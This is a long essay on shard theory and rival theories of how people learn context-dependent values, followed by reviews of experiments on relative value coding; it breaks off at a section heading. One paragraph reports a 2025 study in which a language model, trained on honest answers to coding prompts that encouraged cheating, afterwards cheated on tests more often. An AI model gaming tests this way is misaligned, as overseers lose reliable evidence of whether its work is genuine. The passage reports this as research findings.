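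The general pattern holds across many conditions. In 2014 Nick Haslam, Steve Loughnan and Gina Perry pooled 21 conditions with 740 participants, of whom 43.6 percent continued to the maximum shock. Obedience varied with closeness to the victim, distance from the experimenter and several other features of the situation. But anyone who thinks that people respond to both suffering and authority would have expected this, with or without shard theory. Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that participants who were convinced the shocks were real were less likely to obey, and having to hold the victim's hand down makes it harder to believe he is acting.

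The last case is a shopper who avoids the sweets aisle. At home, after a good lunch, she thinks about her health and has little interest in chocolate. Her world model predicts that if she walks past the chocolate she will want it and buy some, so she plans a route away from it. Her concern for health thus keeps her out of a mental context in which her liking for sweets would outweigh that concern. If she keeps to the route for long enough, the theory predicts that the liking will weaken, because no new rewards strengthen it.

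Her receipts would be misleading, because a year without chocolate on them looks the same as the record of someone who doesn't care for it. If both people had a bowl of chocolate on their desks, they would behave very differently, at least for the first few months.

### Why people can't list their values

The same idea explains why people find it so hard to say what they value. Someone sitting in a study may decide that she cares only about happiness. A friend then asks whether she would like everyone to spend their lives in bed on a drug that makes them blissful. She is horrified, because the question has activated her concerns for achievement, truth and her children, which were inactive when she chose her principle. She can revise the principle, but another example may well lead her to reject the new version too.

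Pope and Turner think that a person can't identify all of her shards. She finds out that she has one when something activates it, and she can't experience or imagine every possible situation. For the same reason, a questionnaire about basic values may miss something that would move her at a hospital bedside.

### Objections and replies

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in October 2022 that shard theory treats the mind as too much of a blank slate. He relied on studies of heritability, which is a ratio of variances like the intraclass correlation:

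heritability = Var(genetic differences) / Var(all differences between people)

Average heritability was 0.49 in a 2015 review of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and more than 14 million twin pairs. For political values it is about 0.4. Heritability also rises with age for some traits, including intelligence, where it goes from about 0.2 in infancy to 0.8 in adulthood. Miller would expect it to fall with age if genes only set up a few rewards at birth and experience determined everything else.

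Turner answered that a trait can be heritable even if genes contain no circuit for it. Mathematical ability is heritable, but evolution can hardly have built in algebra. Genes may affect how quickly some brain areas learn, or how they are initially connected. Pope added that genetic differences in the reward circuits would lead people to different values, and that these circuits keep operating throughout life. Byrnes gave the example of a child with an inborn leaning towards authoritarian ideas. If she grows up sheltered from them, the leaning won't show until she meets them as an adult, so the heritability of political views can rise with age even though people learn them.

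Miller also argued that genes build spines and retinas without needing to locate anything in a finished body, so they could build a fear of death as well. Evolution could certainly favour people who avoid dying, but Pope and Turner doubt that genes could produce a fear of death by wiring fear to a concept the child has yet to learn. Genes might instead make her afraid of heights, pain and loud noises, and she could learn to fear death from those.

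I think these replies answer the charge that heritability refutes shard theory, but they also show how little the theory predicts about heritability. Pope guessed that genes account for about half of the variation in a typical trait, and he thought shard theory ruled out only extreme genetic determinism. Miller also cites evidence that growing up in the same family has little effect on many traits. This may seem odd if values come from experience, but siblings don't have the same experiences, and most twin studies take place within one culture, so they can't measure how much that culture shapes everyone in it.

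Bose, who studied cognitive science, objects that shard theory covers only one of the ways people learn. Rewards shape what people notice. In a 2016 experiment by Brian Anderson and colleagues, coloured circles that had earned volunteers money kept capturing their attention, and more so in people whose brains released more dopamine. But people can also direct their attention deliberately. Someone on a diet may start to reach for juice, remember her diet and have water instead. If she later hears that dieting is bad for her mental health, she can relax the rule at work, at home and on holiday without having to relearn it in each place. Bose concludes that conscious thought makes values less tied to particular contexts than shard theory suggests.

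One could reply by pointing to the baby's planning and the shopper's route through the supermarket. A diet could itself be a shard, with "food" in general as its trigger. That seems reasonable, but it weakens the link between the theory and context-dependent values. The theory would then need to explain why some shards are active almost everywhere and others only at one kitchen table, and Pope and Turner say little about that. Laboratory tests of what people carry over to new settings are more informative on this point than the theory.

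Other readers thought most of the theory was true but that the true parts weren't new. Neuroscientists already had a similar account of the lamprey, a simple fish, in which different brain regions put in bids for actions such as fleeing or nesting and a central structure selects the strongest. Related ideas appear in work on predictive processing and on the mind as a collection of parts. Turner felt that many people who claimed to already know all of the theory had not understood it. He sees its distinctive part as the account of how small, interlocking habits gradually develop into something that can plan. The lamprey provides some evidence for competing bids, but no evidence for this account of development.

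A more serious weakness is that the theory makes no quantitative predictions. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan, who summarised it in nine theses in December 2022, noted that it doesn't define shards precisely or give a procedure for finding them. It also doesn't specify how bids combine. Turner himself has said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake.

Shard theory does rule some things out. Pope and Turner give the made-up example of people becoming timid when tall sunflowers surround them. Hardly anyone has had experiences that would link sunflowers with giving way to others, so if people did behave this way, it would count against the theory. But this is a weak test, since few theories of any kind would lead us to expect timidity among sunflowers.

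Adding a rule for combining bids would make the theory easier to test. Suppose bids add up, as in the formula above. In Milgram's experiments, having to press the victim's hand down reduced the log-odds of obedience by about 1.5, and receiving orders by telephone reduced them by about 1.9. Both changes together should then reduce obedience from 65 percent to about 6 percent. A much higher or lower figure would show that the effects don't add up. Shard theory as it stands would be compatible with either result.

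Some behaviour also seems to conflict with the idea that animals repeat what led to reward. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit up a key for a few seconds and then gave a hungry pigeon grain only if it had not pecked the key. Most of the pigeons kept pecking anyway and lost a good deal of grain. The usual explanation is that pigeons have an inborn tendency to peck at anything that signals food. Shard theory can accept this because it allows for a few inborn reactions. But the more such behaviour there is, the less of an animal's conduct past rewards can explain, and people may have such tendencies too.

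### Which claims can stand alone?

Chan's theses help to show what would be left if parts of the theory turned out to be wrong.

| Thesis | Can it be true without the others? |
|---|---|
| 1. Context-dependent influences make up a decision-maker | Yes, if some of the influences can come from genes or imitation |
| 2. Most shards concern things in the world model, such as juice | Yes, and it also fits a single fixed ranking |
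| 3. Active shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement taught | No, it needs the first |
| 4. Reward is a poor guide to what a learner ends up pursuing | Yes |
| 5. Shards that plan gain control over shards that only react | No, it needs the first and third |
| 6. Values depend heavily on the order of experiences and little on the design of the brain | The part about order can |
| 7. A trainer can reliably shape a learner's values by choosing its rewards | Only if values follow from experience in an orderly way |
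| 8. AI developers need not treat goals that generalise wrongly as a separate problem | No, it needs the seventh |
| 9. The theory is a good description of people | No, it needs most of the others to hold for human brains |

The first thesis matters most for context, and it would hold even if Miller were right about genes, because any shards a person was born with would still be active only at certain times. Chan broadly agrees with the first three theses, but he isn't convinced that shards are the right unit of analysis, and he says the theory doesn't match his inner experience very well.

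The sixth matters most for a person's history. Suppose a man moves to a new town and expects all its restaurants to be terrible. The first one he tries is decent, so he goes back and never finds out that he would have liked the one next door much more. His twin, with the same tastes, starts next door and becomes a regular there. Their favourites differ only because of where they happened to eat first. Chan accepts that simple learning programs behave like this, but expects the effect to be smaller in learners that explore more widely.

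The other half of the sixth thesis is doubtful. Bose points out that a dog with a human's experiences would probably not end up with a human's values. Defenders reply that a dog has different rewards and abilities, so it can't have the same experiences as a human, even in the same house. This reply makes the claim hard to test, because any difference in brains that affected values would probably affect experiences too.

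The seventh thesis is easier to doubt. Parents and teachers have always used praise and punishment to influence what children care about, and the results often surprise them. The thesis could be false even if everything shard theory says about context were true. A woman's present choices might depend entirely on her current shards, even though nobody could work out from her life story what those shards were. In the notation used earlier for her liking for a drink, U(x, c, s), the shards would be part of s, her current state. A forgotten afternoon would still affect her choices if it had strengthened one of those shards, but not otherwise.

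### What the theory leaves out, and later work

The original essay does not explain in any detail how moral reflection, imitation or culture shape values, though all three obviously do. For example, a student may give up meat after reading an argument about animal suffering, even though she has always enjoyed eating it. Pope has suggested that such reflection is a kind of negotiation between shards, in which the argument activates her existing concern for animals and lets it influence what she eats. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same argument doesn't persuade her equally kind flatmate.

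Imitation is harder for shard theory to explain. Children copy people around them from an early age, and Bose thinks most of the ideas behind our long-term plans come from what others tell or show us. Pope and Turner could say that children find it rewarding to be like the people they admire. They would then need to explain whom children admire and why, which is a large part of what a theory of culture has to explain. Several rival theories of learned values start from that question.

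Turner later said he had stopped developing the theory because he was burned out after writing the introductory material and tired of people telling him they already knew all of it. He also felt that he wasn't getting his intuitions across, and that finding out whether real systems develop shards at all mattered more than further theory.

Turner and several colleagues looked for context-dependent goals in 2023 in a small neural network that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. The team found eleven components of the network that tracked the cheese's position, and by changing them they could partly control where the mouse went. Turner takes this as evidence that the network had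 separate goals that depended on context. The experiment does show that a simple reward can leave a learner with more than one goal, but the network is tiny and nobody knows how closely it resembles a brain.

Work from 2025 supports a different part of the theory, the claim that learning strengthens the thoughts behind an action as well as the action itself. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner asked a language model to solve programming problems with instructions that encouraged it to cheat on the tests. They discarded every answer that cheated, then trained the model on the honest ones with the instructions removed. The model then cheated more than before, apparently because the reasoning in the honest answers still included thoughts about cheating. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a way of predicting what AI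 systems will pursue. Its basic units are patterns of thought that become active in particular contexts and gain influence when training rewards the behaviour they produce. These units are very similar to shards. Neither project involved people, so the account of the baby and her juice remains largely untested.

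## How do other theories say values are learned?

Shard theory traces people's values to their own past rewards, which makes it hard to explain why children take on the values of those around them. In an invented example, Hannah grew up in a strict religious community that kept its distance from outsiders, and her parents praised her for being polite but reserved with them. At 20 she moved to a secular city. Three years later she chats to strangers at tram stops and lets friends of friends sleep on her sofa. One evening, during a two-week visit home, a man she doesn't know knocks on her parents' door, says his car has broken down and asks to come in.

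Five theories of how people learn values give different explanations for Hannah's change and different predictions about what she will do at the door.

### Feelings and memories that depend on the setting

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) proposes that values are concepts that carry a good or bad feeling. Sotala wanted a definition that an AI system could use to learn what people value, and he thought choices alone were a poor guide. In one test, children are shown a tray of two treats and a tray of five, and they get the tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats and so get two, even though they understand the rule. An observer who looked only at their choices would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

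In Sotala's account, a concept groups together situations that led to similar rewards, and the feeling attached to it reflects how much reward the person expects. He takes this idea from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation includes what is likely to follow from it:

V(s) = r(s) + γ × V(s′)

Here r(s) is the reward in situation s, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a man's memory of an assault gives a street a value of −10. If γ is 0.9 and nothing else good or bad happens on the way, the road leading to that street has a value of −9, and leaving the house to go there has a value of −8.1. Dread can spread this way to situations that are harmless in themselves. Someone who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, and later become anxious about any occasion when a friend might suggest one.

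The feelings also change with the person's condition and surroundings. Rats normally dislike very salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that state. Salt had only ever been unpleasant for them, so past rewards can't explain the change. Their brains seem to recalculate its value from what their bodies need. Similarly, a woman walking alone at night may feel uneasy on a street that she likes by day.

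In Sotala's account, intrinsic values are concepts that keep their good feeling after the original rewards stop, while instrumental values lose their appeal. Hannah may have started to enjoy meeting strangers because that was how she made friends in the city. If her enjoyment is still instrumental, it should fade in a place where strangers never become friends. Sotala also mentions possible evidence that people permanently absorb the norms of the culture they live in from about age 9 to 15, years that Hannah spent at home.

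Srivastava and Schrater (2015), in *Learning What to Want*, try to explain preferences without any stored feeling or value. In their theory, people remember which options they had on past occasions and which of them were acceptable. An acceptable option need not have been the best one, since a person may have taken it because it was closest or because somebody asked her to. When she faces a new choice, she averages over her memories and gives more weight to occasions that resemble the present one:

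R(x) = Σ p(r | x, c) × p(x | c) × p(c | o) / Σ p(x | c) × p(c | o)

Both sums run over the remembered contexts c. p(r | x, c) is how often option x was acceptable in context c, and p(x | c) is how often it was available there. p(c | o) is how likely she is to recall that context when she sees the current options, o.

They illustrate this with a diner imagined by the psychologist Duncan Luce. In plain restaurants, the diner has found salmon acceptable 70 percent of the time and steak 30 percent of the time. In good restaurants, these figures are reversed. The menu lists only salmon and steak, so he assumes the restaurant is plain and chooses salmon. Then the waiter mentions frogs' legs. If the diner now thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the restaurant is good, salmon scores 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4 and steak scores 0.6. He switches to steak, though he has learned nothing new about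 either dish and doesn't want frogs' legs.

A person who chooses like this can still have a stable ranking. Srivastava and Schrater argue that this happens if she ranks any two options the same way wherever she meets both, if her rankings fit together across contexts, and if she has met each option without the other equally often. The last condition often fails in everyday life. Suppose that at a restaurant serving both dishes, steak was acceptable 60 percent of the time and salmon 40 percent, while at a fish restaurant salmon was acceptable 90 percent of the time. If both places come to mind equally easily, steak scores 0.6 and salmon 0.65, so she will order salmon, although steak did better where both were available. Economics experiments usually give participants equal exposure to all the options, so they may make preferences look more stable than they are elsewhere.

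The theory also implies that whenever people return to an earlier set of options, they will return to their earlier choice. If people were gradually discovering fixed preferences, the reversals should stop. Srivastava and Schrater cite experiments in which the same people reversed their choices repeatedly. These experiments give their view some support, but later studies have found that the influence of a useless extra option, at least one of the effects they rely on, often fails to appear.

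### Habits, language and approval

Taken literally, this theory implies that someone driving to work for the 2,000th time consults 1,999 memories first. Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge that familiar choices actually take less effort than new ones. A simple explanation is that people store the results of past decisions and reuse them. Conjecture, an AI safety company, distinguishes direct optimisation, which searches for the best action each time, from amortised optimisation, which learns a rule for going straight from a situation to an action:

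Direct: choose the action a with the highest U(a, s)
Amortised: choose a = f(s), where f comes from earlier cases

A driver who compares every route on a map is optimising directly, while one who turns left at the church because she always does is using f. If a bridge on their route closes, the first driver changes her route as soon as she hears about it, but the second may still drive to the bridge the next morning.

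Beren Millidge, a researcher in neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that people mostly act in the amortised way and add slow, effortful planning when they need it. This would explain why their values often conflict and vary with the situation, because thousands of separately learned responses need not agree. It would also explain why someone can keep a habit of thought for years after giving up the belief behind it.

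Millidge gives culture a much larger role than shard theory does. He argues that once people are fed, warm and safe, they receive few strong rewards, so they rely instead on ideas about what they should do. They pick up most of these ideas from others, largely through language. In his account, the brain arranges concepts in a kind of space where ideas that often occur together end up close to each other, and a feeling about one idea spreads to those nearby. Suppose someone's liking for an idea depends linearly on its position, and she rates one idea 8 and another 0. If hearing them together moves the second idea a quarter of the way towards the first, its rating rises to 2, so she may come to like it without ever having a reason to.

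Millidge thinks this is why people who agree about one political issue tend to agree about others that have no logical connection to it. The same process could have changed how Hannah felt about strangers. At home she heard about them in conversations about danger and temptation, but in the city she heard about them in conversations about travel and friendship. Her feelings could therefore have improved even if no stranger had ever done her any good.

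Steven Byrnes objected that the wish to impress friends is as basic a reward as food, so rewards don't become rare when people are comfortable. He also doubted that words matter so much, since people can easily value one meaning of a word and not another. Millidge replied that he meant abstract concepts in general, and that people seek status by living up to the ideals of those around them, so the same wish for approval can produce opposite behaviour in two communities. This reply makes the theory more plausible in Hannah's case, but also makes it harder to tell whether she has taken on the city's values or is just trying to fit in. Millidge calls the theory speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong.

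### Values that hold in every setting

In *The psychology of ultimate values* (2021), the psychologist Francesco Rigoli argues that people's highest values don't depend on context, even though they grow out of experiences that do. He starts with basic values, which are experiences that feel good or bad from birth, such as food, pain and the approval of others. Contextual values are things that lead to those experiences in a particular setting, such as a token that might get an animal food in a laboratory but nowhere else. An ultimate value is a general rule, such as "follow God's commandments" or "seek money", that leads to good experiences in most settings. The brain selects the rule that does best overall, and from then on the person follows it for its own sake.

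His main example is Alexander the Great, who has to choose between a life of conquest, philosophy or luxury. Each aim calls for a different action in each place, and Rigoli gives each action a probability of leading to a good experience:

| Aim | Battlefield | Palace | Public square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | Charge the enemy: 0.9 | Rally the nobles: 0.4 | Parade: 0.9 |
| Philosophy | Flee: 0.2 | Talk to philosophers: 0.4 | Talk to philosophers: 0.5 |
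| Luxury | Flee: 0.2 | Drink: 0.6 | Court women: 0.3 |

The brain then asks which aim is most likely, given that a good experience occurs:

P(aim | reward) ∝ P(aim) × Σ P(place) × P(reward | aim, place)

Suppose Alexander has no initial leaning and expects to spend half his time at the palace and a quarter in each of the other places. Conquest averages 0.65, luxury 0.425 and philosophy 0.375, which gives them probabilities of 45, 29 and 26 percent. He therefore chooses conquest, and pursues it even at the palace, where he would enjoy drinking more. Rigoli suggests that people evolved to pursue the same value across situations because it makes decisions easier. For example, someone who never lies doesn't have to work out each time whether lying would benefit them.

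Strong cues can still override an ultimate value for a while. A man who cares most about his family may drink when he walks past a bar, because the sight of it makes one setting dominate his thinking. In the model, a cue raises the weight of the places where it usually appears. Rigoli supposes that Alexander notices palace cues 90 percent of the time at the palace and 20 percent of the time elsewhere. With the mix of places above, noticing a palace cue puts luxury slightly ahead of conquest, at 38 percent to 35. In Rigoli's own version, conquest starts with 70 percent and luxury with 20, and he writes that the palace cues reverse this. The formula doesn't give that result, because conquest's lead is too large. The example also shows that a cue should have little effect on someone whose ultimate value is far ahead of the others.

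Rigoli thinks that people may form ultimate values mainly in childhood and adolescence, but that they are more open to new ones when they are uncertain which is best. Moving to a city could make Hannah uncertain, since behaviour that people approved of at home may puzzle people there. He doesn't work out in detail how people learn the probabilities. He also allows that several ultimate values might operate at once, in proportion to their probabilities, which would make a person's highest values less uniform than the main theory implies.

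AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in 2024 that people think about their values much as they think about facts. People say things like "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but it turned out that my parents wanted it," as if correcting a mistake. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain treats rewards as evidence about what we value and updates its beliefs to match, so many apparent changes in values are discoveries about what we already valued.

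In one example, someone tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. She concludes that she values them, but then learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. She decides that people have an inborn aversion to putting insects in their mouths. She would have felt disgusted whatever she valued, so she gives the disgust less weight.

Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose it rains on 30 percent of nights, a sprinkler runs on 30 percent of nights independently of the rain, and either one wets the pavement. If the pavement is wet in the morning, the probability that it rained is 0.3/0.51, or about 59 percent. If you then learn that the sprinkler ran, the probability drops back to 30 percent, because the sprinkler is enough to explain the wet pavement. Hannah might likewise reason that her unease around strangers came from her upbringing, so the unease is weak evidence of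 what she really values.

Several readers objected to the idea that there is something constant to discover. One argued that if he tries a food and dislikes it, he has learned about the food, not his values. He said that a teenager who gives up a grand philosophy has changed, as wine changes in a barrel, and that there is no need to suppose an unobservable deeper value stayed the same. Another reader gave the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless while she is ill. Nothing she could ever observe would show whether illness hides a constant love of singing or she loves singing only when she is well.

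Wentworth replied that this is common with things we have to infer. Even if we knew the speed of every particle in a gas, a statistical model would leave some uncertainty about the temperature, yet temperature is still a useful concept. That uncertainty becomes tiny when there are many particles, but falling ill many more times would not help the singer decide between the two descriptions. Wentworth and Lorell also say that they are describing how people reason, and that people may think as if they had real, fixed values even if they don't. Their theory allows values to change if a person's rewards change consistently over a long period.

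The idea that people are learning about something fixed does have a testable consequence. Someone who reasons well about a fixed quantity can't predict which way her estimate of it will move:

E[estimate tomorrow] = estimate today

An ideal reasoner who could predict a correction to her beliefs about her own values would already have made it. So if a student confidently expects to care more about money at 40, she expects her values to change, not to discover that she always cared about it. Real people reason less well than this, but it would be informative to know how often they correctly predict which way their values will change.

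### What would Hannah do at the door?

Sotala's theory implies that going home could revive her childhood feelings about strangers, so she may feel uneasy before she has thought about the man. She will probably keep him on the doorstep if she permanently absorbed her community's norms as a teenager, or if her liking for strangers depended on what they brought her in the city. If that liking has become intrinsic, she may let him in. Sotala concedes that his theory is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, and it doesn't settle whether she will let him in.

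Srivastava and Schrater's theory more clearly predicts that Hannah will become reserved as soon as she gets home and welcoming again as soon as she leaves. The options at her parents' door are the ones she always had there, so they mainly bring back memories of home. Suppose memories of home get 90 percent of the weight and memories of the city get 10 percent. Letting a stranger in was acceptable 10 percent of the time at home and 80 percent in the city, while helping him from the doorstep was acceptable 90 percent of the time at home and 30 percent in the city. At home, letting him in then scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17, and helping him from the doorstep scores 0.84. Back in the city, with the weights reversed, letting him in scores 0.73 and helping him from the doorstep scores 0.36.

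Millidge's theory also suggests that she will probably be reserved, particularly if her parents are in the room, because the wish for approval that made her open in the city now encourages reserve. But three years of opening doors may have given her a new habit, and the theory doesn't specify whether the old habit or the new one will be stronger. It suggests that her feelings about strangers will drift back towards her family's if she stays long enough, hearing them talk about outsiders every day.

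In Rigoli's theory, the woman's choice depends on which rule she follows. If she adopted "treat everyone as an equal" in the city, she should let the man in even if it upsets her parents. But perhaps her ultimate value has always been to follow God's commandments. In the city she took this to mean being kind to strangers, and at home it means respecting her parents' rules. She would then behave differently in the two places without any change in her ultimate value. An observer would need to know her rule to predict what she will do, and might be tempted to choose a rule afterwards that fits what she did.

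If Wentworth and Lorell are right, Hannah may believe that she was never really reserved and had only learned to act that way. She would still believe this when she visited home, so even if she felt uneasy when the man knocked, she would put the feeling down to her upbringing and let him in, unless she decided to humour her parents. But if she found during the visit that she had missed the closeness of a community that keeps to itself, she may conclude instead that her openness in the city was the act. Which of these two conclusions should count is a separate question.

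Her behaviour on one evening would not settle much, since at least three of the theories can explain it if she keeps the man outside. So can shard theory, because the house is full of cues for her old responses. Further observations would be more useful:

| Observation | Theory it favours |
|---|---|
| Her unease varies from evening to evening, and she lets strangers in only when it is low | Sotala's |
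| She changes at once on every visit home, and changes back each time she leaves | Srivastava and Schrater's |
| She is welcoming when her parents are out and reserved when they are in | Millidge's |
| She lets strangers in everywhere, even when it costs her a great deal of approval | Rigoli's |
| Her unease stops affecting her once she has traced it to her upbringing | Wentworth and Lorell's |

None of these would be conclusive. For example, Hannah might be reserved in front of her parents out of kindness, whatever she values, and this would look just like a wish for approval. Someone could check by asking her to vote on whether her parents' community should give money to a shelter for travellers, with no way for her parents to find out how she voted.

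It is hardest to establish whether she changed in the city or discovered something about herself there. Her own account is poor evidence, because people tend to remember their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they were. A record from before she left would be better. If her diary at 15 describes how much she enjoyed talking to a lost hiker when nobody was watching, it is reasonable to say the city revealed a liking she already had. If she met plenty of strangers in private at that age and they bored her, it is more natural to say she changed. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that she had the liking all along and her upbringing suppressed it so thoroughly that even her diary didn't show it, but then no record of her youth could count against their view.

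## What happens to a learned value in a new setting?

We can't easily predict what Hannah will do at her parents' door, partly because nobody recorded what she learned in the city. Experimenters avoid this problem by giving people something new to value. In the standard experiment, a participant sees two unfamiliar symbols on a screen, picks one and finds out whether it has won her anything. At first, symbol A appears only with B, and C only with D. After a few dozen rounds, she usually knows which symbol in each pair is better. The experimenter then offers her A and C together for the first time, often without warning.

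If she has learned how much each symbol is worth, the new choice should be easy. But to do well until then, she only needed to know which symbol in each pair was better.

### How a worse option can win

Relative coding means learning how good an option is compared with the others in the same setting. Suppose one pair of options pays 10 and 8 points, and another pays 3 and 1. A purely relative learner rescales each payoff by the range of its pair:

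relative value = (payoff − lowest in pair) / (highest in pair − lowest in pair)

The 10 becomes 1 and the 8 becomes 0, while the 3 becomes 1 and the 1 becomes 0. She makes no mistakes with these values as long as the pairs stay together. But if she has to choose between the 8 and the 3, she takes the 3.

Most people probably keep some track of the actual amounts too. Dividing the payoffs by 10 puts them on a similar scale, and w is the weight of the relative part:

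value = (1 − w) × payoff/10 + w × relative value

The 8 is then worth 0.8 − 0.8w and the 3 is worth 0.3 + 0.7w. The 3 is worth more when 1.5w is greater than 0.5, so she makes the worse choice when w is greater than one third.

| w | Value of the 8 | Value of the 3 | She chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | the 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.44 | the 8 |
| 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.53 | either |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | the 3 |
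| 1 | 0 | 1 | the 3 |

In other choices across pairs, she still prefers the 10 to the 3 and the 8 to the 1 at any w below 1. Within the original pairs she always picks the better option, whatever w is, so someone who saw only those choices could not tell that she would later choose wrongly.

An advantage of relative coding is that someone whose judgements are a little noisy will confuse the 3 and the 1 less often. They are only 0.2 apart when divided by 10, but 1 apart after rescaling.

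Researchers have not settled on a single formula. *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data*, published in 2026, uses a mixture like the one above, except that the absolute part rescales payoffs by the range of the whole experiment. With that change, the learner starts making the worse choice at w = 0.36. Another approach divides each payoff by one plus the total of its pair. The 10 becomes 10/19, or 0.53, and the 3 becomes 3/5, or 0.6, so this learner would take the 3 even over the 10. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* reports six experiments designed to compare such formulas with purely absolute learning, and the absolute model gave the worst predictions on average.

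### What participants chose

*Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making* (Klein, Ullsperger and Jocham, 2017) reports three experiments with 30, 24 and 21 people. A winning symbol paid 3 cents, and participants also saw whether the other symbol would have won. In the third experiment, symbol A won 60 percent of the time and was paired with a symbol that won 10 percent of the time. Symbol C won 80 percent of the time and was paired with one that won 70 percent of the time. When participants first had to choose between A and C, they clearly preferred A, even though it won less often.

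In the first two experiments, participants also learned about two symbols that both won 80 percent of the time, one paired with a symbol that won 20 percent of the time and the other with a symbol that won 60 percent. They tended to prefer the one that had been paired with the weaker symbol, which suggests that the sudden change had not simply confused them, because confusion should produce random choices.

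Klein and colleagues concentrated on the first choice in each new pair, because after that choice participants started to see results and could learn again. When one symbol was better, they learned this within a few rounds. Even on the first choice, relative coding explains only part of what people did. In the first two experiments, the relative model assigned an average probability of 62 to 63 percent to the option the participant chose. The absolute model assigned 42 to 43 percent, which is worse than the 50 percent that random guessing would give.

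The second group did the task in a brain scanner. Activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from reward, rose when the chosen symbol won and fell when the other one would have won. The team found no region that seemed to learn the absolute worth of both symbols, though they note the scanner could have missed brief signals.

In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* (2018), Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues varied the size of the payoffs. Their 60 participants learned about four pairs of symbols. With one pair they could win a euro, with another win 10 cents, with the third lose 10 cents, and with the fourth lose a euro. In each pair, one symbol produced the win or loss 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Afterwards, participants chose between the symbols in every possible pairing, without seeing any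 results.

A symbol that won 10 cents three quarters of the time is worth 7.5 cents on average, and one that won a euro a quarter of the time is worth 25 cents. But participants chose the 10-cent symbol in 71 percent of the choices in which it appeared and the euro symbol in only 41 percent, and they preferred the 10-cent symbol when choosing between the two. They also tended to prefer a symbol that occasionally lost 10 cents to one that occasionally won 10 cents, apparently because the first had been the better option in its original pair and the second had been the worse option in its own.

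Bavard and colleagues found that a mixture of absolute and relative values predicted these choices better than either alone. If w is the weight on relative value and a euro counts as 1, the 10-cent symbol is worth 0.075(1 − w) + 0.75w and the euro symbol is worth 0.25 whatever w is, so the preference should reverse once w exceeds about 0.26. In the final test, w averaged 0.50 overall, 0.34 for the 20 people who saw only the results of their own choices, and 0.58 for the 40 who sometimes also saw what the other symbol would have paid.

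Relative coding was stronger in people who had noticed that the symbols came in fixed pairs, so it does not seem to be a sign of inattention. It also developed with practice, since the absolute model predicted choices better in the first 40 rounds of a session and the relative model predicted them better in the last 40. Experience in one setting can therefore improve people's choices there while making the values they learn less useful elsewhere.

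One possible mechanism is that getting the answer right is itself rewarding. *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, which draws on the choices of 800 people, proposes such a reward in addition to the points. The 3 would then gain value because choosing it had so often been correct.

A simpler explanation is repetition. Participants had spent the learning rounds choosing the 10-cent symbol and avoiding the less successful euro symbol, and they may have just kept doing so. The 2025 paper *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* proposes that repetition biases choices in such experiments. Klein and colleagues found no sign that people preferred symbols they had chosen more often, but their groups were so small that they could have missed a moderate effect.

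Barakchian, Vahabie and Nili Ahmadabadi (2022), in *Implicit Counterfactual Effect in Partial Feedback Reinforcement Learning*, also found relative coding after allowing for repetition. Two of their symbols were worth 64 points on average, but one had been paired with a symbol worth 54 and the other with a symbol worth 44. When participants first chose between the two 64-point symbols, about two thirds took the one that had been paired with the 44-point symbol. This was true even of participants who had never seen what the unchosen symbol would have given them, which makes the result more relevant to everyday life, where people rarely learn what the other option would have brought. However, the effect was no longer statistically significant over four repetitions of the choice.

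Barakchian and colleagues also asked participants to estimate how much each symbol paid. Participants gave similar and fairly accurate estimates for the two symbols of equal value. So people may know roughly what each option is worth and still lean towards the one that used to look good by comparison.

### The same reversal in 11 countries

Most of this research used participants from rich Western countries. Anlló, Bavard and colleagues (2023), in *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD*, repeated the experiment with 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Some pairs of symbols gave 10 points or nothing, and others gave 1 point or nothing. Participants later faced similar choices with the odds and points written out.

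| Choice | Took the better option after learning by trial and error | Took the better option after reading the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% chance of 10 points, or 25% chance of 1 | 70% | about 90% |
| 75% chance of 10 points, or 75% chance of 1 | 56% | about 90% |
| 25% chance of 10 points, or 75% chance of 1 | 33% | about 60% |

In the middle row, one symbol gave a reward ten times as large as the other's, with the same probability. Participants had seen these rewards many times, but they chose the better symbol only slightly more often than chance. In the last row, the better option was worth 2.5 points on average and the other was worth 0.75, but participants chose the worse one two thirds of the time. In each of the 11 countries, they chose the better option less than half the time.

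Caution could explain some of these choices, since people should take the safer option if 10 points are worth less than three times as much to them as 1 point. But the same people usually took the riskier option when they could read the odds. Attitudes to the written gambles also differed between countries, while the reversal after learning did not clearly differ.

The samples were too small to rule out moderate differences, though. With about 51 people per country, each country's figure has a margin of error of around 8 percentage points. Participants were also young, averaging 24 years old, and the research institutions recruited them through their usual channels. Anlló and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover the variety within each country.

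This first version called relative coding a "hardcoded" feature of human cognition. The published version, *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (2024), more cautiously describes it as consistently present across countries.

### When people expect to compare across settings

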